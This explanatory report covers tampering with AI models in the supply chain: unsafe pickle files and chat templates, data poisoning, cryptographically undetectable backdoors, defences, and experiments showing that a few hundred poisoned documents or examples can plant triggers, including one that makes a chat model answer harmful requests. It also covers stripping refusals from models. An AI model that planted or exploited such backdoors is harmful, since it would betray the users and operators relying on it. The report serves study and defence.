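# Tampering with AI models, and how reused models pass on security flaws

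## What an AI model consists of, how it is reused and where it can be altered

An AI model is a computer program whose behaviour comes mostly from numbers learned in training, called weights, rather than from rules written by a programmer. Few organisations train a large model from scratch. Most adapt one that somebody else has published, usually on a model hub (a public site, such as Hugging Face, where anyone can download models). Everyone who handles the model along the way can change it, on purpose or by accident, and people who build on the result may inherit the change without knowing. Such changes can compromise the model's integrity, which means that the model is what its maker intended, with no unauthorised change to its data, weights, code or settings.

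### The parts of a distributed model

A published model is a folder of files. On Hugging Face, the folder can hold weights, configuration files, code, evaluation results and a descriptive page called a model card (IlSoftware.it, *NVIDIA acquista Hugging Face?*). For a language model, six parts shape what the user sees. One of them, the system prompt, often comes from whoever runs the model rather than from the folder.

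| Part | What it holds | Data or code |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | The numbers learned in training, often billions of them | Data in some file formats; in pickle files they come wrapped in instructions that Python carries out |
| Architecture code | The program that arranges the weights in layers and does the arithmetic | Code |
| Tokenizer | The vocabulary and rules for cutting text into numbered pieces | Normally data |
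| Configuration file | Settings such as the number and size of the layers | Data, though an entry can lead some loading software to run code |
| Chat template | The pattern that joins instructions, user messages and replies into one text | A limited kind of code, with conditions |
| System prompt | Standing instructions that come before every conversation | Ordinary text |

A model's weights are numbers, but some of the file formats used to store them can hold other things too. Saving a model (serialisation) turns it from data in a computer's memory into a file, and loading reverses the process. *I Don't Care How You Hide It, I Care What You Do* (Ali and Case, 2026) describes SafeTensors and GGUF as formats that hold only weights. PyTorch, a widely used machine learning toolkit, instead builds on pickle, Python's general-purpose way of saving objects.

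Pickle has to handle objects of any type, including new types that programmers define, so it cannot rely on a fixed list of things to rebuild. A pickle file therefore contains a sequence of instructions, such as creating a list, fetching a function, calling it with given values and storing the result, which are carried out when the file is loaded. The functions in a model file normally rebuild tables of numbers, but those in a tampered file can start another program during loading, before anyone has used the model. That program has the same permissions as the process that loaded the file, which in a company may include access to customer records. Attackers have put such files on public hubs.

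Configuration files can cause similar problems. *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain* (Nguyen, Le and Babar, 2026) cites earlier research on malicious configurations that run code during loading without changing the model file.

Chat templates are easier to overlook. A language model receives one long string of text, and the template determines where the system prompt goes, how the user's turn is marked and what comes just before the reply. Because a template can contain conditions, it can add an instruction to some conversations and not others. In *Trust at Inference Time*, the software company Splunk considered a GGUF file that is correct in every other respect but carries a template that quietly steers the model, without any retraining. Describing GGUF as "weights only" is therefore not quite accurate. The security company Pillar Security points out that anyone who opens a template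 can read its logic, but people do not yet treat templates as code that matters for security.

### How one model becomes another

A derived model is made from another model, called its base model. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025), a study of the Hugging Face ecosystem, counts a model as derived if it takes another model's weights and then modifies them through further training, quantisation or merging. A model that shares only another model's architecture or code does not count.

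Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on a smaller, more specific dataset. It can adjust every weight, but developers often leave the original weights unchanged and train an adapter, a small set of extra weights that attaches to the model. In the most common type, LoRA, the adapter for a weight matrix *W* is the product of two thin matrices, *B* and *A*, and the model computes with *W* + *BA* instead of *W*. If *W* has 4,096 rows and columns, it holds about 16.8 million numbers. If *B* has 16 columns and *A* has 16 rows, together they hold about 131,000, less than 1% as many. An adapter is therefore a small file that strangers can easily share, but it can change the behaviour of the whole model.

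Quantisation stores the weights with fewer bits so that the model needs less memory. A model with 27 billion weights takes up 54 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight and about 14 at 4 bits. Four bits allow only 16 values per weight, so the software typically divides the weights into small groups, stores a scale for each group and rounds every weight to the nearest available value. The quantised copy behaves much like the original, but almost none of its stored numbers are the same.

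Merging combines several models into one. *Can a Crow Hatch a Falcon?* (2025), a study of model lineage, describes the usual method as averaging the parents' parameters, which works when the parents have the same shape. Distillation trains one model (the student) on the outputs of another (the teacher). The student may inherit none of the teacher's weights, so a definition of derived models based strictly on weights excludes it. When studying inherited flaws, it makes more sense to count the student as derived, because it learns to imitate whatever appears in the teacher's outputs.

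### How many models there are, and how they are related

Hugging Face's *Models* page listed 3,192,960 public models in late October 2026. The total was a little over 2.26 million at the end of 2025, according to IlSoftware.it.

Nobody knows how many of them derive from others. Uploaders can name a parent model in a tag, but *We Should Chart an Atlas of All the World's Models* (2025) found that, when the hub held about 1.5 million models, fewer than 30% of uploaders did so. The rest of the models include both base models and derived models whose uploaders left the tag blank. Developers have built more than 170,000 models from Alibaba's Qwen models, according to 凤凰网's *Hugging Face报告：中国模型领跑全球开源AI* (2026), a Chinese news article on Hugging Face's autumn survey. That is roughly one in twenty public models.

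Such counts depend heavily on what they exclude. *The ATOM Report* (2026), which measures the use of open language models, excludes derivatives with five or fewer downloads and re-uploads for local use, such as GGUF copies. Those exclusions are reasonable for measuring who builds on whom, but they leave out a large part of the population relevant to security. *Towards Semantic Versioning of Open Pre-trained Language Model Releases on Hugging Face* (2024) found that quantised versions made up about 69% of the 15,287 language-model releases it examined. Pillar Security put GGUF at roughly 88% of the more than 180,000 quantised models on the hub in January 2026.

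*Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) reconstructs family trees from the records of 1.86 million models. One example is a Granite model from IBM with 146 descendants over five generations. Of its eighteen direct children, five were fine-tuned and thirteen quantised. Only two of the eighteen, both fine-tuned, had children of their own. A flaw in IBM's original could in principle have reached all 146 descendants, while a flaw introduced in one of the quantised copies would not have passed to any other model, though each copy may have had many users.

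A derivative can have more family links than the base model it came from. Among 143 relatives of Qwen 2.5-7B in *Can a Crow Hatch a Falcon?*, the version tuned to follow instructions had the most. Someone who wants to reach many models therefore does not have to get into the laboratory that made the base model. Laufer and colleagues also found that model cards, which document a model, tend to get shorter from parent to child and rely more on templates and automatic text. The provenance of a model (the record of where it came from and what was done to it) is often poorest for the copies furthest from the source.

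### What counts as tampering

Stealing a model's weights breaches their secrecy. The theft may cost the owner a lot of money and help the thief prepare other attacks, but the owner's copy still works as before. A breach of integrity changes the model, and can happen even when the weights are already public. Publishing the weights does not itself affect their integrity.

Attacks that only change the input are also separate from tampering with the model. In their joint guidance, *Artificial intelligence and machine learning Supply chain risks and mitigations*, New Zealand's National Cyber Security Centre and agencies in several other countries call it evasion when someone crafts a message to get past a spam filter. A jailbreak, which persuades a chatbot to break its rules, also changes only the input, so the model is unchanged when the conversation ends.

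The boundary between tampering and hostile input is not always clear. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (Natanzi and Tang, 2026) uses integrity in a wider sense that includes the documents a system retrieves, its outputs and its logs. Under the narrower definition, a malicious web page that a chatbot reads while answering is hostile input, but it counts as tampering once it enters a training set.

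Integrity also always means that a file matches what a particular maker released. If someone uploads a model with a hidden flaw and a customer receives an exact copy, the file's integrity is intact even though the model is bad.

### Four routes, from the laboratory to the bank

Someone can make unauthorised changes to a model's training data, its weights, the files that accompany the weights, or the hardware or settings used to run it, and an inspector would have to look in a different place for each. If the training data is bad, the training process still works as designed, so the finished model matches the laboratory's records. An inspector can detect altered weights by comparing the file with a trustworthy copy, if one exists. A hostile template or loading script can accompany weights that are bit-for-bit identical to the original. A change to the running machine can leave every file on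 the disk intact.

Suppose a laboratory trains a language model and publishes it. A volunteer makes a smaller, quantised copy. A bank downloads the copy, fine-tunes it on old loan applications and uses it to recommend decisions on new ones.

The easiest way to tamper with a model at the laboratory is through its training data. Data poisoning means placing harmful examples in that data so that the trained model misbehaves. An outsider can do this without access to the laboratory by publishing text on pages that the laboratory's software will later collect. Coalition for Secure AI's *Establish Risks and Controls for the AI Supply Chain* (2025), a guide from an industry group, adds that the data could also be poisoned by anyone with write access to the data store or anyone who controls a software package that the laboratory uses to clean its data. The same guide notes that different teams usually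 handle successive stages of training, and that the model sits in storage between stages. An insider with permission to write to that storage could alter the weights directly, and a programmer who can edit the architecture code could build a flaw into the model's calculations.

The volunteer can tamper with the model without breaking into anything. A published model gives white-box access, meaning that anyone with a private copy can inspect and change its weights. The volunteer could alter the weights before rounding them, swap the tokenizer or the chat template, or save the result in a format that runs code. Anyone who steals the volunteer's hub password can do the same under a trusted name. The bank cannot detect tampering by comparing its download with the laboratory's release, because honest quantisation also changes nearly every stored number. A checksum (a short fingerprint of a file)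 would confirm only that the bank received what the volunteer uploaded. NCSC New Zealand notes that such checks on datasets do not cover changes made before publication.

When the bank fine-tunes the model, an employee who can edit old loan records, or a company that sells the bank extra ones, can again influence the training through the data. So can whoever supplies a ready-made adapter. Once the model is running, an administrator can rewrite the system prompt or point the service at a different version, and the cloud company that owns the servers has physical and administrative control of them. The Coalition for Secure AI also warns that the ready-built binaries that drive specialised chips may contain compromised code.

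Loan applicants have the least access. They have black-box access, which means they can send inputs and read outputs. An applicant can fool the model with a cleverly worded form, but can alter it only if the bank later retrains it on the forms applicants submit.

### Backdoors, and how to measure them

If tampering makes a model worse at its job, somebody is likely to notice. A backdoor is harder to notice because it is a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input meets a particular condition, called the trigger. The trigger might be an odd phrase, a small mark in a picture or a subject of conversation. The bank's model could judge applications sensibly for years but approve any that contain a certain phrase. All four routes can lead to a backdoor, which may be in the weights, the architecture code or a condition inside a chat template.

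Researchers usually report a backdoor's strength as its attack success rate, the share of test inputs containing the trigger that produce the backdoor behaviour. If testers add the trigger phrase to 1,000 applications that deserve rejection and the model approves 950, the rate is 95%. A model that approves every application would score 100% without having a backdoor, so a careful test also measures how often the model approves the same applications without the phrase and whether its accuracy on ordinary cases has dropped.

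### What reuse can pass on or remove

Reuse can pass on a planted flaw. If someone at the laboratory hid a backdoor in the base model, the bank may inherit it through the volunteer's copy, and the person who planted it would know a trigger that the bank does not. Experiments are needed to determine whether the backdoor survives rounding and further training.

A base model can also pass on an ordinary weakness that nobody planted, such as being reliably confused by a certain style of wording. An attacker can study the public base model, find inputs that exploit the weakness and then try them on the bank's private version. Because no one has tampered with the model, even a perfect record of its integrity would not reveal the weakness.

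A reused model can inherit weaknesses from its parent's files as well as from its behaviour. Nguyen and colleagues describe a text sentiment classifier, downloaded more than 655,000 times, that security scanners had flagged because loading its pickle file could run code. Developers had fine-tuned 24 other models from it, and some of these kept the unsafe format. The team found 419 fine-tuned derivatives of all the flagged models in the study. The true number is probably higher, because the team relied on parent tags, which most uploaders leave blank.

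Finally, reuse can remove a protection. Safeguards are trained behaviours, such as refusing dangerous requests, that limit a model's misuse, and they are stored in the same weights that later training adjusts. Natanzi and Tang list fine-tuning that removes safeguards among the typical vulnerabilities of the stage after initial training. The bank could weaken them by accident while teaching the model about loans, without any attacker being involved. Other people remove them deliberately and advertise it. The trending list on Hugging Face in late October 2026 included at least three derivatives with "uncensored" or "abliterated" in their names (the second is hobbyists' slang for editing a model's weights until it stops refusing), and two of them showed more than 1.7 million downloads each. The uploaders chose these names, which don't prove how the models behave, but the download counts show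 that there is demand for such models.

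## What theory proves about hiding, finding and removing backdoors

The bank in the earlier example could check its loan model by trying it on many applications or by examining its weights. Cryptographers have proved that some backdoors would escape either check unless the tester could solve the hard problems that modern cryptography relies on.

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) defines what makes a backdoor undetectable. Suppose a bank hires a company to train a classifier, a model that sorts inputs into classes (here, approve or reject). The company hands over the classifier but keeps a secret key. With the key, it can reverse the decision on any application by altering the application very slightly, so it could charge applicants for guaranteed approval. The backdoor is undetectable if no efficient test can distinguish this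 classifier from an honestly trained one noticeably better than by guessing. A test is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem. The paper gives separate proofs for testers with black-box access and testers with white-box access.

Proofs of this kind are conditional. They show that anyone who could detect the backdoor could also solve a mathematical problem that cryptographers believe is infeasible.

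### A backdoor that no amount of querying can find

The crudest backdoor uses a password. The classifier checks some unimportant digits of the input and, if they match a stored value, outputs what the attacker wants. In *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models*, Kalavasis, Sotiraki and colleagues (2024) point out that anyone who reads the code will see the password, and that anyone who learns it can use it on any other input.

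Goldwasser and her co-authors replace the password with a digital signature. In a signature scheme, the owner of a secret key can sign any message, and anyone can check the signature with a matching public key. Without the secret key, no one can feasibly produce a valid signature for a new message, even after seeing many signed messages.

The company treats each application as a message followed by some inessential digits, such as the last digits of the loan amount. It installs a small circuit alongside the ordinary classifier to check whether those digits are a valid signature of the message. They almost never are, so the classifier's decision stands. To activate the backdoor, the company signs the message and writes the signature into the inessential digits. The check then succeeds, and the circuit reverses the decision.

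The backdoored and original classifiers differ only on inputs that carry a valid signature. Finding such an input without the secret key would require forging a signature, so black-box testing cannot detect the backdoor. The backdoor does not measurably reduce accuracy. The construction works for any classifier, does not need the training data and assumes only the existence of one-way functions, which are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. It is also non-replicable, meaning that seeing backdoored inputs does not help an outsider make new ones.

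A white-box inspector might still notice the checking circuit, and Goldwasser and colleagues do not try to hide it. They show that a network of about four layers can check some signatures, so a deep model can contain the circuit without becoming deeper. This makes the circuit easier to overlook but does not prove that an inspector would miss it.

Further training may not help the bank either. The same paper proves that anyone can rewrite a neural network so that it computes exactly the same function but has a gradient of zero for every loss function. The new network is similar in size and has one extra layer. Gradient descent, the usual training method, moves weights along the gradient, so it would leave this network unchanged. A bank that tried to fine-tune it would presumably notice that the training had no effect. An attacker who wanted to avoid notice would protect only the signature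 check in this way, and most natural versions of the check already resist gradient descent.

### Hiding a backdoor in the random numbers

White-box undetectability is much harder to achieve, and the 2022 proofs cover only simple networks. The main one concerns random Fourier features, a method for training a network with one hidden layer. For each hidden unit *i*, the algorithm draws a random vector *gᵢ* and a random offset *bᵢ*. It then trains only the output weights *wᵢ*, and the finished classifier computes

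sign( Σ *wᵢ* · cos(2π(*gᵢ*·*x* + *bᵢ*)) ).

A dishonest company runs this algorithm faithfully on the correct data, but draws the vectors *gᵢ* from a different distribution. Each looks like an ordinary random vector, but along one secret direction their values cluster at regular intervals instead of spreading out smoothly. The company can therefore choose a small step in that direction that shifts every cosine by about half a cycle. This shift turns each cosine into its negative, so every term in the sum changes sign and the decision flips, whatever output weights the training produced.

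To detect the tampering, an inspector would have to tell the clustered vectors from ordinary ones, which is the Continuous Learning With Errors problem. This is at least as hard as finding approximately shortest vectors in lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions). Much encryption designed to withstand quantum computers relies on the difficulty of that lattice problem. A similar construction for networks of ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and leave positive ones unchanged, relies on the difficulty of finding a fully connected group of nodes hidden in a large random graph.

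Triggering the backdoor in an input with *d* features takes a change of size only about *d*^ε, where the attacker can choose a small ε. Models without a backdoor also make mistakes on slightly altered inputs, but those alterations typically have a size of about √*d*. With 10,000 features and ε = 0.1, the backdoor needs a change of roughly 2.5, compared with 100 for a model without one, ignoring constant factors.

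Making the company prove that it ran the agreed algorithm on the agreed data would not protect the bank, because the company tampered only with the random numbers. The bank would have to supply those numbers itself or have several parties generate them jointly. The attacker also has a weakness, because activating the backdoor always adds the same key to the input. Anyone who sees one application before and after the change can subtract one from the other to get the key, then use it on any application.

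Most neural networks today start with random weights and then train every layer. Goldwasser and colleagues leave open whether a backdoor planted in the starting weights could survive this training.

### Obfuscated networks and language models

Kalavasis and colleagues extend white-box undetectability to networks trained by any method, provided the honest company also obfuscates its networks before release. Obfuscation rewrites a program so that it does the same thing but nobody can understand how. A company might do this to protect trade secrets. The proof uses a strong form called indistinguishability obfuscation. With this form, if two programs of the same size give the same output for every input, no efficient test can tell their obfuscated versions apart.

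An honest company trains a network, converts it into a circuit of logic gates, obfuscates the circuit and converts the result back into a network. A dishonest company does the same but adds a hidden check just before the obfuscation. The check feeds some low-order digits of the input to a pseudorandom generator, which stretches a short seed into a string twice as long that no efficient test can distinguish from a random one. It then compares the output with a stored string. The company made the stored string by running the generator on a secret seed, so it knows which digits will pass.

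The proof that an inspector cannot find the check starts by supposing that the stored string is truly random. With 128-bit seeds and 256-bit strings, at most 2¹²⁸ of the 2²⁵⁶ possible strings come from any seed, so almost certainly no input could pass the check. The circuit would then behave exactly like the clean one, and obfuscation would make the two indistinguishable. In the real backdoor, the string is made from a seed, but by the definition of a pseudorandom generator, no efficient test can distinguish it from a random one. The backdoored network is therefore indistinguishable from the clean one. If the company also requires a signature, the backdoor becomes non-replicable.

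Text has no low-order digits, so the version for language models assumes a way to hide bits in an ordinary-looking prompt, such as through a pattern of misspellings. Kalavasis and colleagues do not build such a method, and leave non-replicability for language models as an open problem.

| Backdoor | Models | Undetectable even with | Assumption | Can someone who has seen it used reuse it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
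| Signature check | Any classifier | Black-box access | One-way functions | No |
| Tampered Fourier features | One hidden layer of cosines | White-box access | Hardness of lattice problems | Yes |
| Tampered ReLU features | One hidden layer of ReLU units | White-box access | Hardness of finding hidden groups in random graphs | Yes |
| Check inside an obfuscated classifier | Any classifier that its maker obfuscates | White-box access | Indistinguishability obfuscation and one-way functions | No |
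| Check inside an obfuscated language model | Any language model that its maker obfuscates | White-box access | The same, plus a way to hide bits in text | Yes, as built |

Kalavasis and colleagues call their constructions purely theoretical. The guarantee compares a backdoored obfuscated model with a clean obfuscated one, but publishers do not normally obfuscate models this way. A bank could refuse a model that had been obfuscated like this.

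*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) describes how Draguns and colleagues (2024) built a backdoor by compiling cryptographic operations directly into the weights of a transformer, the type of network behind most current language models. Draguns and colleagues claim that the backdoor is "unelicitable", meaning that even someone who has all the weights cannot feasibly find an input that sets it off. This differs from undetectability, since an inspector might notice something odd in the weights without being able to trigger the backdoor.

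### Recognising a trigger when it arrives

An attacker who wants to use a backdoor eventually has to send the trigger. A defender who watches the model in use therefore gets information that an inspector of the bare model lacks. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, study this situation as a game:

1. The attacker chooses a distribution of inputs and an honest function *f* from a known class of functions.
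2. Chance picks a trigger from that distribution.
3. The attacker chooses a backdoored function *f\** from the same class. It must differ from *f* on the trigger, and on no more than a fraction ε of all inputs.
4. The defender receives either *f* with an ordinary random input or *f\** with the trigger, and has to say which.

The trigger must be random and unknown to the attacker when they choose *f*. Otherwise, the attacker could start with a function that already had an oddity at that point and "backdoor" it by removing the oddity, and the defender would see the same thing in both cases.

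In one defence, the defender runs the suspect function on a small random sample of inputs, uses the results to learn what value to expect on the input being checked, and compares that with the actual value. Because *f\** rarely differs from *f*, the sample will usually contain no corrupted values. The defender repeats this with fresh samples and takes a majority vote.

With unlimited computing time, the best confidence a defender can reach is 1 minus a constant times ε·VC, or one half if that is larger. Here ε is the fraction of inputs the backdoor changes, and VC, the Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension, is the largest number of points that functions in the class can label in every possible way. Such a defender therefore catches rarer backdoors more easily. If the VC dimension is 1,000, the defender can be nearly certain only when the backdoor changes far fewer than one input in 1,000. The VC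 dimension of neural networks grows with the number of weights, so near certainty for a very large model requires an extremely rare backdoor. Cryptographic backdoors can be that rare, but then the defender is held back by limited computing time.

Christiano and colleagues prove that every class of functions that can be learned efficiently can also be defended efficiently. Some other classes can be defended efficiently but not learned efficiently. For small decision trees with uniformly random inputs, a defender needs only the time it takes to run one tree once, which is less than the time needed to learn the tree. But the class of all circuits of polynomial size has no efficient defence if indistinguishability obfuscation and certain other cryptographic tools exist.

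### Backdoors planted through labels

In that game, the attacker can choose any function in the class. An attacker who can only poison training data has much less freedom, and Kaneko proves that this restriction rules out cryptographic protection for a large group of backdoors.

Suppose an attacker has a rule that determines which inputs are triggers. The attacker uses the rule to label training examples, pairing triggers with a malicious response and all other inputs with a normal one. Nothing else in the training depends on the rule. If the backdoor works, the trained model also gives the intended response to triggers and non-triggers that were not in the training data. The training procedure is then, by definition, a learning algorithm for the rule, because it takes labelled examples of the rule and produces a model that applies it to new inputs.

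A defender can use the same algorithm. If the attacker installed the rule with 5,000 labelled examples, a defender with 5,000 examples of the same kind can repeat the training and get a model that recognises triggers equally well. An efficient poisoning attack can therefore install only rules that an efficient algorithm can learn. A secret key does not help the attacker, because either the key is in the prompt, where a white-box defender can read it, or it reached the weights only through the labels, and the same argument applies. Reconstructing the rule here means having a program that applies it, and the defender may still be unable to describe the rule in words.

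None of this contradicts the earlier constructions, which put the secret into the model through the random numbers or the weights. The proof doesn't cover those methods, or attackers who optimise the training inputs themselves against a secret key.

Kaneko tested the argument on instruction-tuned versions of four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters (Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B). In each run, Kaneko trained one copy of a model as the attacker, to give a fixed reply to triggers, and another copy as the defender, to answer yes or no when shown a possible trigger. Both copies received the same number of labelled examples.

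In one experiment, the inputs were lists of 16 numbers between 0 and 1,023. An easy rule asked whether the number in one secret position was at least 512. A hard rule multiplied each number by a secret weight, added the results, and asked whether the remainder after division by 1,024 was at least 512. With 10,000 triggers to learn from, the attackers' accuracy on new inputs was 86–94% under the easy rule, and the defenders' was 85–93%. Under the hard rule, both stayed within two percentage points of chance (50%). The attackers' models still fitted 82–87% of their training examples for the hard rule, so they had memorised examples without learning the rule. Lists of 16 numbers are too short to make the hard rule cryptographically secure, so the experiment shows only that it could not be learned by ordinary fine-tuning, which is also the method the attackers used.

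Another experiment used triggers that required between one and ten particular strings to appear together. More strings made the rule harder for both attackers and defenders. The typical number of examples needed to get below 5% error was either the same for both or differed by one step on a scale where each step was roughly triple the last. Kaneko also tried three published attacks, based on sentence structure, writing style and word statistics. Averaged over the four models, attackers reached 79–90% accuracy and defenders 80–88%.

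The main weakness is that the defender needs triggered examples, and a bank that has just downloaded a model has none. Kaneko suggests that they could come from deliberate attempts to break the model or from investigations after an attack, but acknowledges that an attacker can make them hard to collect by keeping triggers rare. When a trigger reconstruction tool supplied candidates instead, the defender usually succeeded with up to eight strings, but with ten strings most runs failed even with 10,000 examples. The tool also searched for inputs that produced the attacker's reply, which a real defender might not know.

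### Removing a backdoor without finding it

Detection may be infeasible, but in some cases a defender can skip it. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024), in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, borrow a method from the 1980s for correcting faulty programs. Their introductory example is a program that adds and subtracts whole numbers, wrapping around at some maximum as a clock does at twelve. It gives wrong answers on 15% of inputs, scattered at random. To find *x* + *y*, the user picks a random number *u* and calls the program three times:

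1. to compute *x* + *u*;
2. to compute *y* − *u*;
3. to add the two results.

The random number cancels out, leaving *x* + *y*. The program receives the original pair only by chance, so it does not matter if the program gets that pair wrong. If errors in the three calls are independent, all three are right with probability 0.85³, or about 61%, so a single corrected answer is wrong at most about 39% of the time.

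That is worse than the 15% average error, but it applies to every input, including those on which the program always fails. Repeating the procedure with new random numbers and taking the most common answer quickly reduces the error. If the repeats are also independent, a majority of 101 answers is wrong about 1% of the time.

The example depends on the errors being scattered. The third call always receives two numbers whose sum is *x* + *y*, so an attacker could defeat the method by corrupting every pair with one particular sum. The constructions for machine learning must withstand errors placed by an attacker.

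One method is for models that predict a number when the true relationship is close to linear. For a given input, the defender draws two random points that lie on a straight line with it, chosen so that each point taken alone is uniformly distributed over the input range. The model is accurate on most of that range, so it is usually accurate at both points. The defender extends the line through the model's two predictions to the original input, repeats the process and takes the median. The number of calls to the model does not depend on the number of input features, but extending the line magnifies errors. For 100 features, the basic guarantee requires the model to be about 2,000 times more accurate on most inputs than the corrected answer. The method also works for polynomials, but it uses more points on the line, and the magnification of errors rises steeply with the degree.

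Another construction produces a whole clean model. It works for yes-or-no labels on binary inputs when the labels are close to a "Fourier-heavy" function. Such a function is a weighted sum of components, none with a very small weight, and each component depends on whether an odd or even number of certain inputs are set. Examples include shallow decision trees and functions that depend on only a few inputs. The defender queries the suspect model to find which components matter, then measures their weights again on fresh labelled data. Any sufficiently accurate model would yield the same list of components, so the attacker's choices don't affect the clean model.

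These results assume that inputs are uniformly distributed, which real loan applications are not. Some assumption about the data is unavoidable, because Goldwasser and colleagues show that without one, cleaning a model through black-box access cannot in general take fewer resources than training a new one. They describe their work as preliminary evidence that the approach could help with real models, and the proofs do not cover tasks such as writing text.

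A seemingly simpler defense is to add random noise to the input and average the model's answers. Goldwasser and colleagues proved in 2022 that this blocks backdoors whose changes to the input are small compared with the noise. But an attacker who knows the noise level can plan for a larger change, and adding more noise makes the model less accurate. An attacker targeting a particular input can also corrupt the model's answers to the inputs around it, so that their average is wrong.

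### Four separate questions

Whether a model contains a backdoor, what triggers it, whether an outsider can trigger it and whether anyone can remove it are separate questions. For example, a backdoor may use a signature check that the attacker has not hidden. A white-box inspector can see that the backdoor exists and that any input with a valid signature under a certain public key will trigger it. The inspector cannot produce such an input, but can remove the backdoor by cutting out the checking circuit.

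When a backdoor is planted by tampering with a model's random features, no efficient inspector can even tell that it exists. It may still be possible to remove the backdoor if the model's task is one of the few for which the correction methods work.

Kaneko's proof concerns only what triggers the backdoor. It assumes that the defender already has triggered examples, and so knows that the backdoor exists and can set it off. In the game that Christiano and colleagues analyse, the defender only has to judge whether a given input triggers the backdoor, which requires less than finding the full rule for what triggers it.

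A method that removes a backdoor without detecting it doesn't show whether the model had one. A bank that used such a method could trust its loan decisions again, but would have no evidence against the company that trained the model.

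## Experiments on poisoned training data

Language models learn mostly from public web text, so outsiders can try to poison them. Researchers have measured how much poisoned text an attack requires and whether its effects last until the model reaches users.

### Why outsiders can change web data

In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) described two ways for an outsider to get chosen content into a dataset. One exploits datasets distributed as lists of web addresses. The image collection LAION-400M, for example, gives the address and caption of each picture, and each user downloads the pictures separately, sometimes years after the list was made. By then some domain names have expired, and whoever buys one controls what its addresses return. For $60, the team could have replaced 0.01% of the pictures in LAION-400M. For $1,000, an attacker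 could have bought between 0.02% and 0.79% of each of the ten datasets the team studied, though the captions would have stayed the same.

The other method is to edit a Wikipedia article just before it is copied into one of the periodic snapshots that dataset makers use. Someone can time the edit because the snapshots copy articles in a predictable order. Volunteers usually undo vandalism within minutes, but the snapshot keeps the edit even after they correct the live page.

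Carlini and colleagues knew of no real attack on a dataset of this size. They suggested publishing a fingerprint of each picture with its address, so that a replaced picture would no longer match, and six of the ten datasets adopted this. A picture that has only been harmlessly changed, such as by resizing, also fails to match. For Wikipedia, they suggested copying articles in random order or holding back recent edits until moderators have had time to review them.

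### From a share of the data to a number of documents

In early experiments on pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from general text, researchers assumed that an attacker controls a fixed percentage of the data. Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024), in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, trained models of 600 million to 7 billion parameters from scratch and tested four attacks. With 0.1% of the data poisoned, three of the four still had a measurable effect after the team fine-tuned the models into chatbots. The simplest attack, which makes a model produce gibberish when its input contains a trigger, persisted after fine-tuning even with only 0.001% of the data poisoned.

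If attackers had to poison a fixed percentage of the training data, larger models would be harder to poison, because developers train them on more text. Developers measure text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and a common rule of thumb is to train on 20 tokens per parameter. A model with 13 billion parameters would then need 260 billion tokens, and an attacker who had to poison 0.1% of them would need to plant 260 million. For a model with 500 billion parameters, the attacker would need to plant 10 billion.

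Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* by training 72 models from scratch. They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters on 20 tokens per parameter, and also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount. For each of these eight combinations of model size and data amount, they scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the data, and they ran each setup three times.

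Each poisoned document began like an ordinary one, followed by the trigger and then random text. To test a model, the team gave it 300 ordinary passages, with and without the trigger, and measured the perplexity of what it wrote next. Perplexity measures how improbable a text is, so it is low for fluent writing and high for gibberish. An increase of more than 50 with the trigger meant that the text was visibly degraded.

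With 250 documents, the rise exceeded 200 at every model size. With 100 documents, the attack failed at every size. The poisoned documents averaged about 1,680 tokens, so for the largest model:

- 250 × 1,680 = 420,000 poisoned tokens
- 420,000 ÷ 260 billion ≈ 0.00016% of the training data

The same 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the smallest model's data, more than twenty times their share of the largest model's data, yet the attack was no more effective on the smallest model. An attacker would have needed about 155,000 documents of this length to make up 0.1% of the largest model's data. Souly and colleagues suggest that larger models learn from fewer examples, which would offset the smaller share of poisoned data.

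The number of poisoned documents needed was only roughly constant across model sizes. Anthropic, an AI company, ran the study with the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute. In the charts Anthropic published, the smallest model was the last to pick up the backdoor from 250 documents and ended with a rise of about 240, compared with 400 or more for the others. With 500 documents, all four sizes behaved much alike.

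Souly and colleagues then tested a different behaviour, switching from English to German after a trigger. They used Pythia, a public model with 6.9 billion parameters whose developers had released copies from partway through training, and resumed training from the halfway point. They varied the poisoned share from 0.1% to 5%, and success again depended on how many poisoned examples the model had seen. When they put many poisoned examples in the same training step, the model needed more of them, perhaps because it has to adjust its weights a certain number of times to learn the behaviour.

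The gibberish backdoor is the least worrying kind because it could make a model useless on certain pages but would not leak data or help anyone do harm. The team chose it because they could measure it during pretraining, whereas a backdoor that switches off refusals can be measured only after the model has been trained to refuse.

### Poisoned fine-tuning data and continued clean training

Souly and colleagues poisoned fine-tuning data to study a more harmful behaviour. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a chat model from Meta, on data that included examples in which a harmful request contained a trigger and received a helpful answer. An equal number of harmful requests had no trigger and received a refusal, and the rest of the data was harmless. Adding up to a hundred times more harmless data made little difference to the number of poisoned examples required. In one run with 100 poisoned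 examples out of 1,000, the model complied with 96% of harmful requests that contained the trigger and refused all those without it.

The team got a similar result with GPT-3.5 Turbo, which they fine-tuned through OpenAI's public service. For the switch to German, 50 to 90 poisoned examples produced an attack success rate above 80%, whether the dataset held 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples. Ninety examples are 9% of the smallest dataset and 0.09% of the largest.

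The number of poisoned examples required depends on how the developer trains the model. With 1,000 examples in total, it rose from 20 to 90 as the team reduced the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the weights. An outside attacker would not normally know the learning rate.

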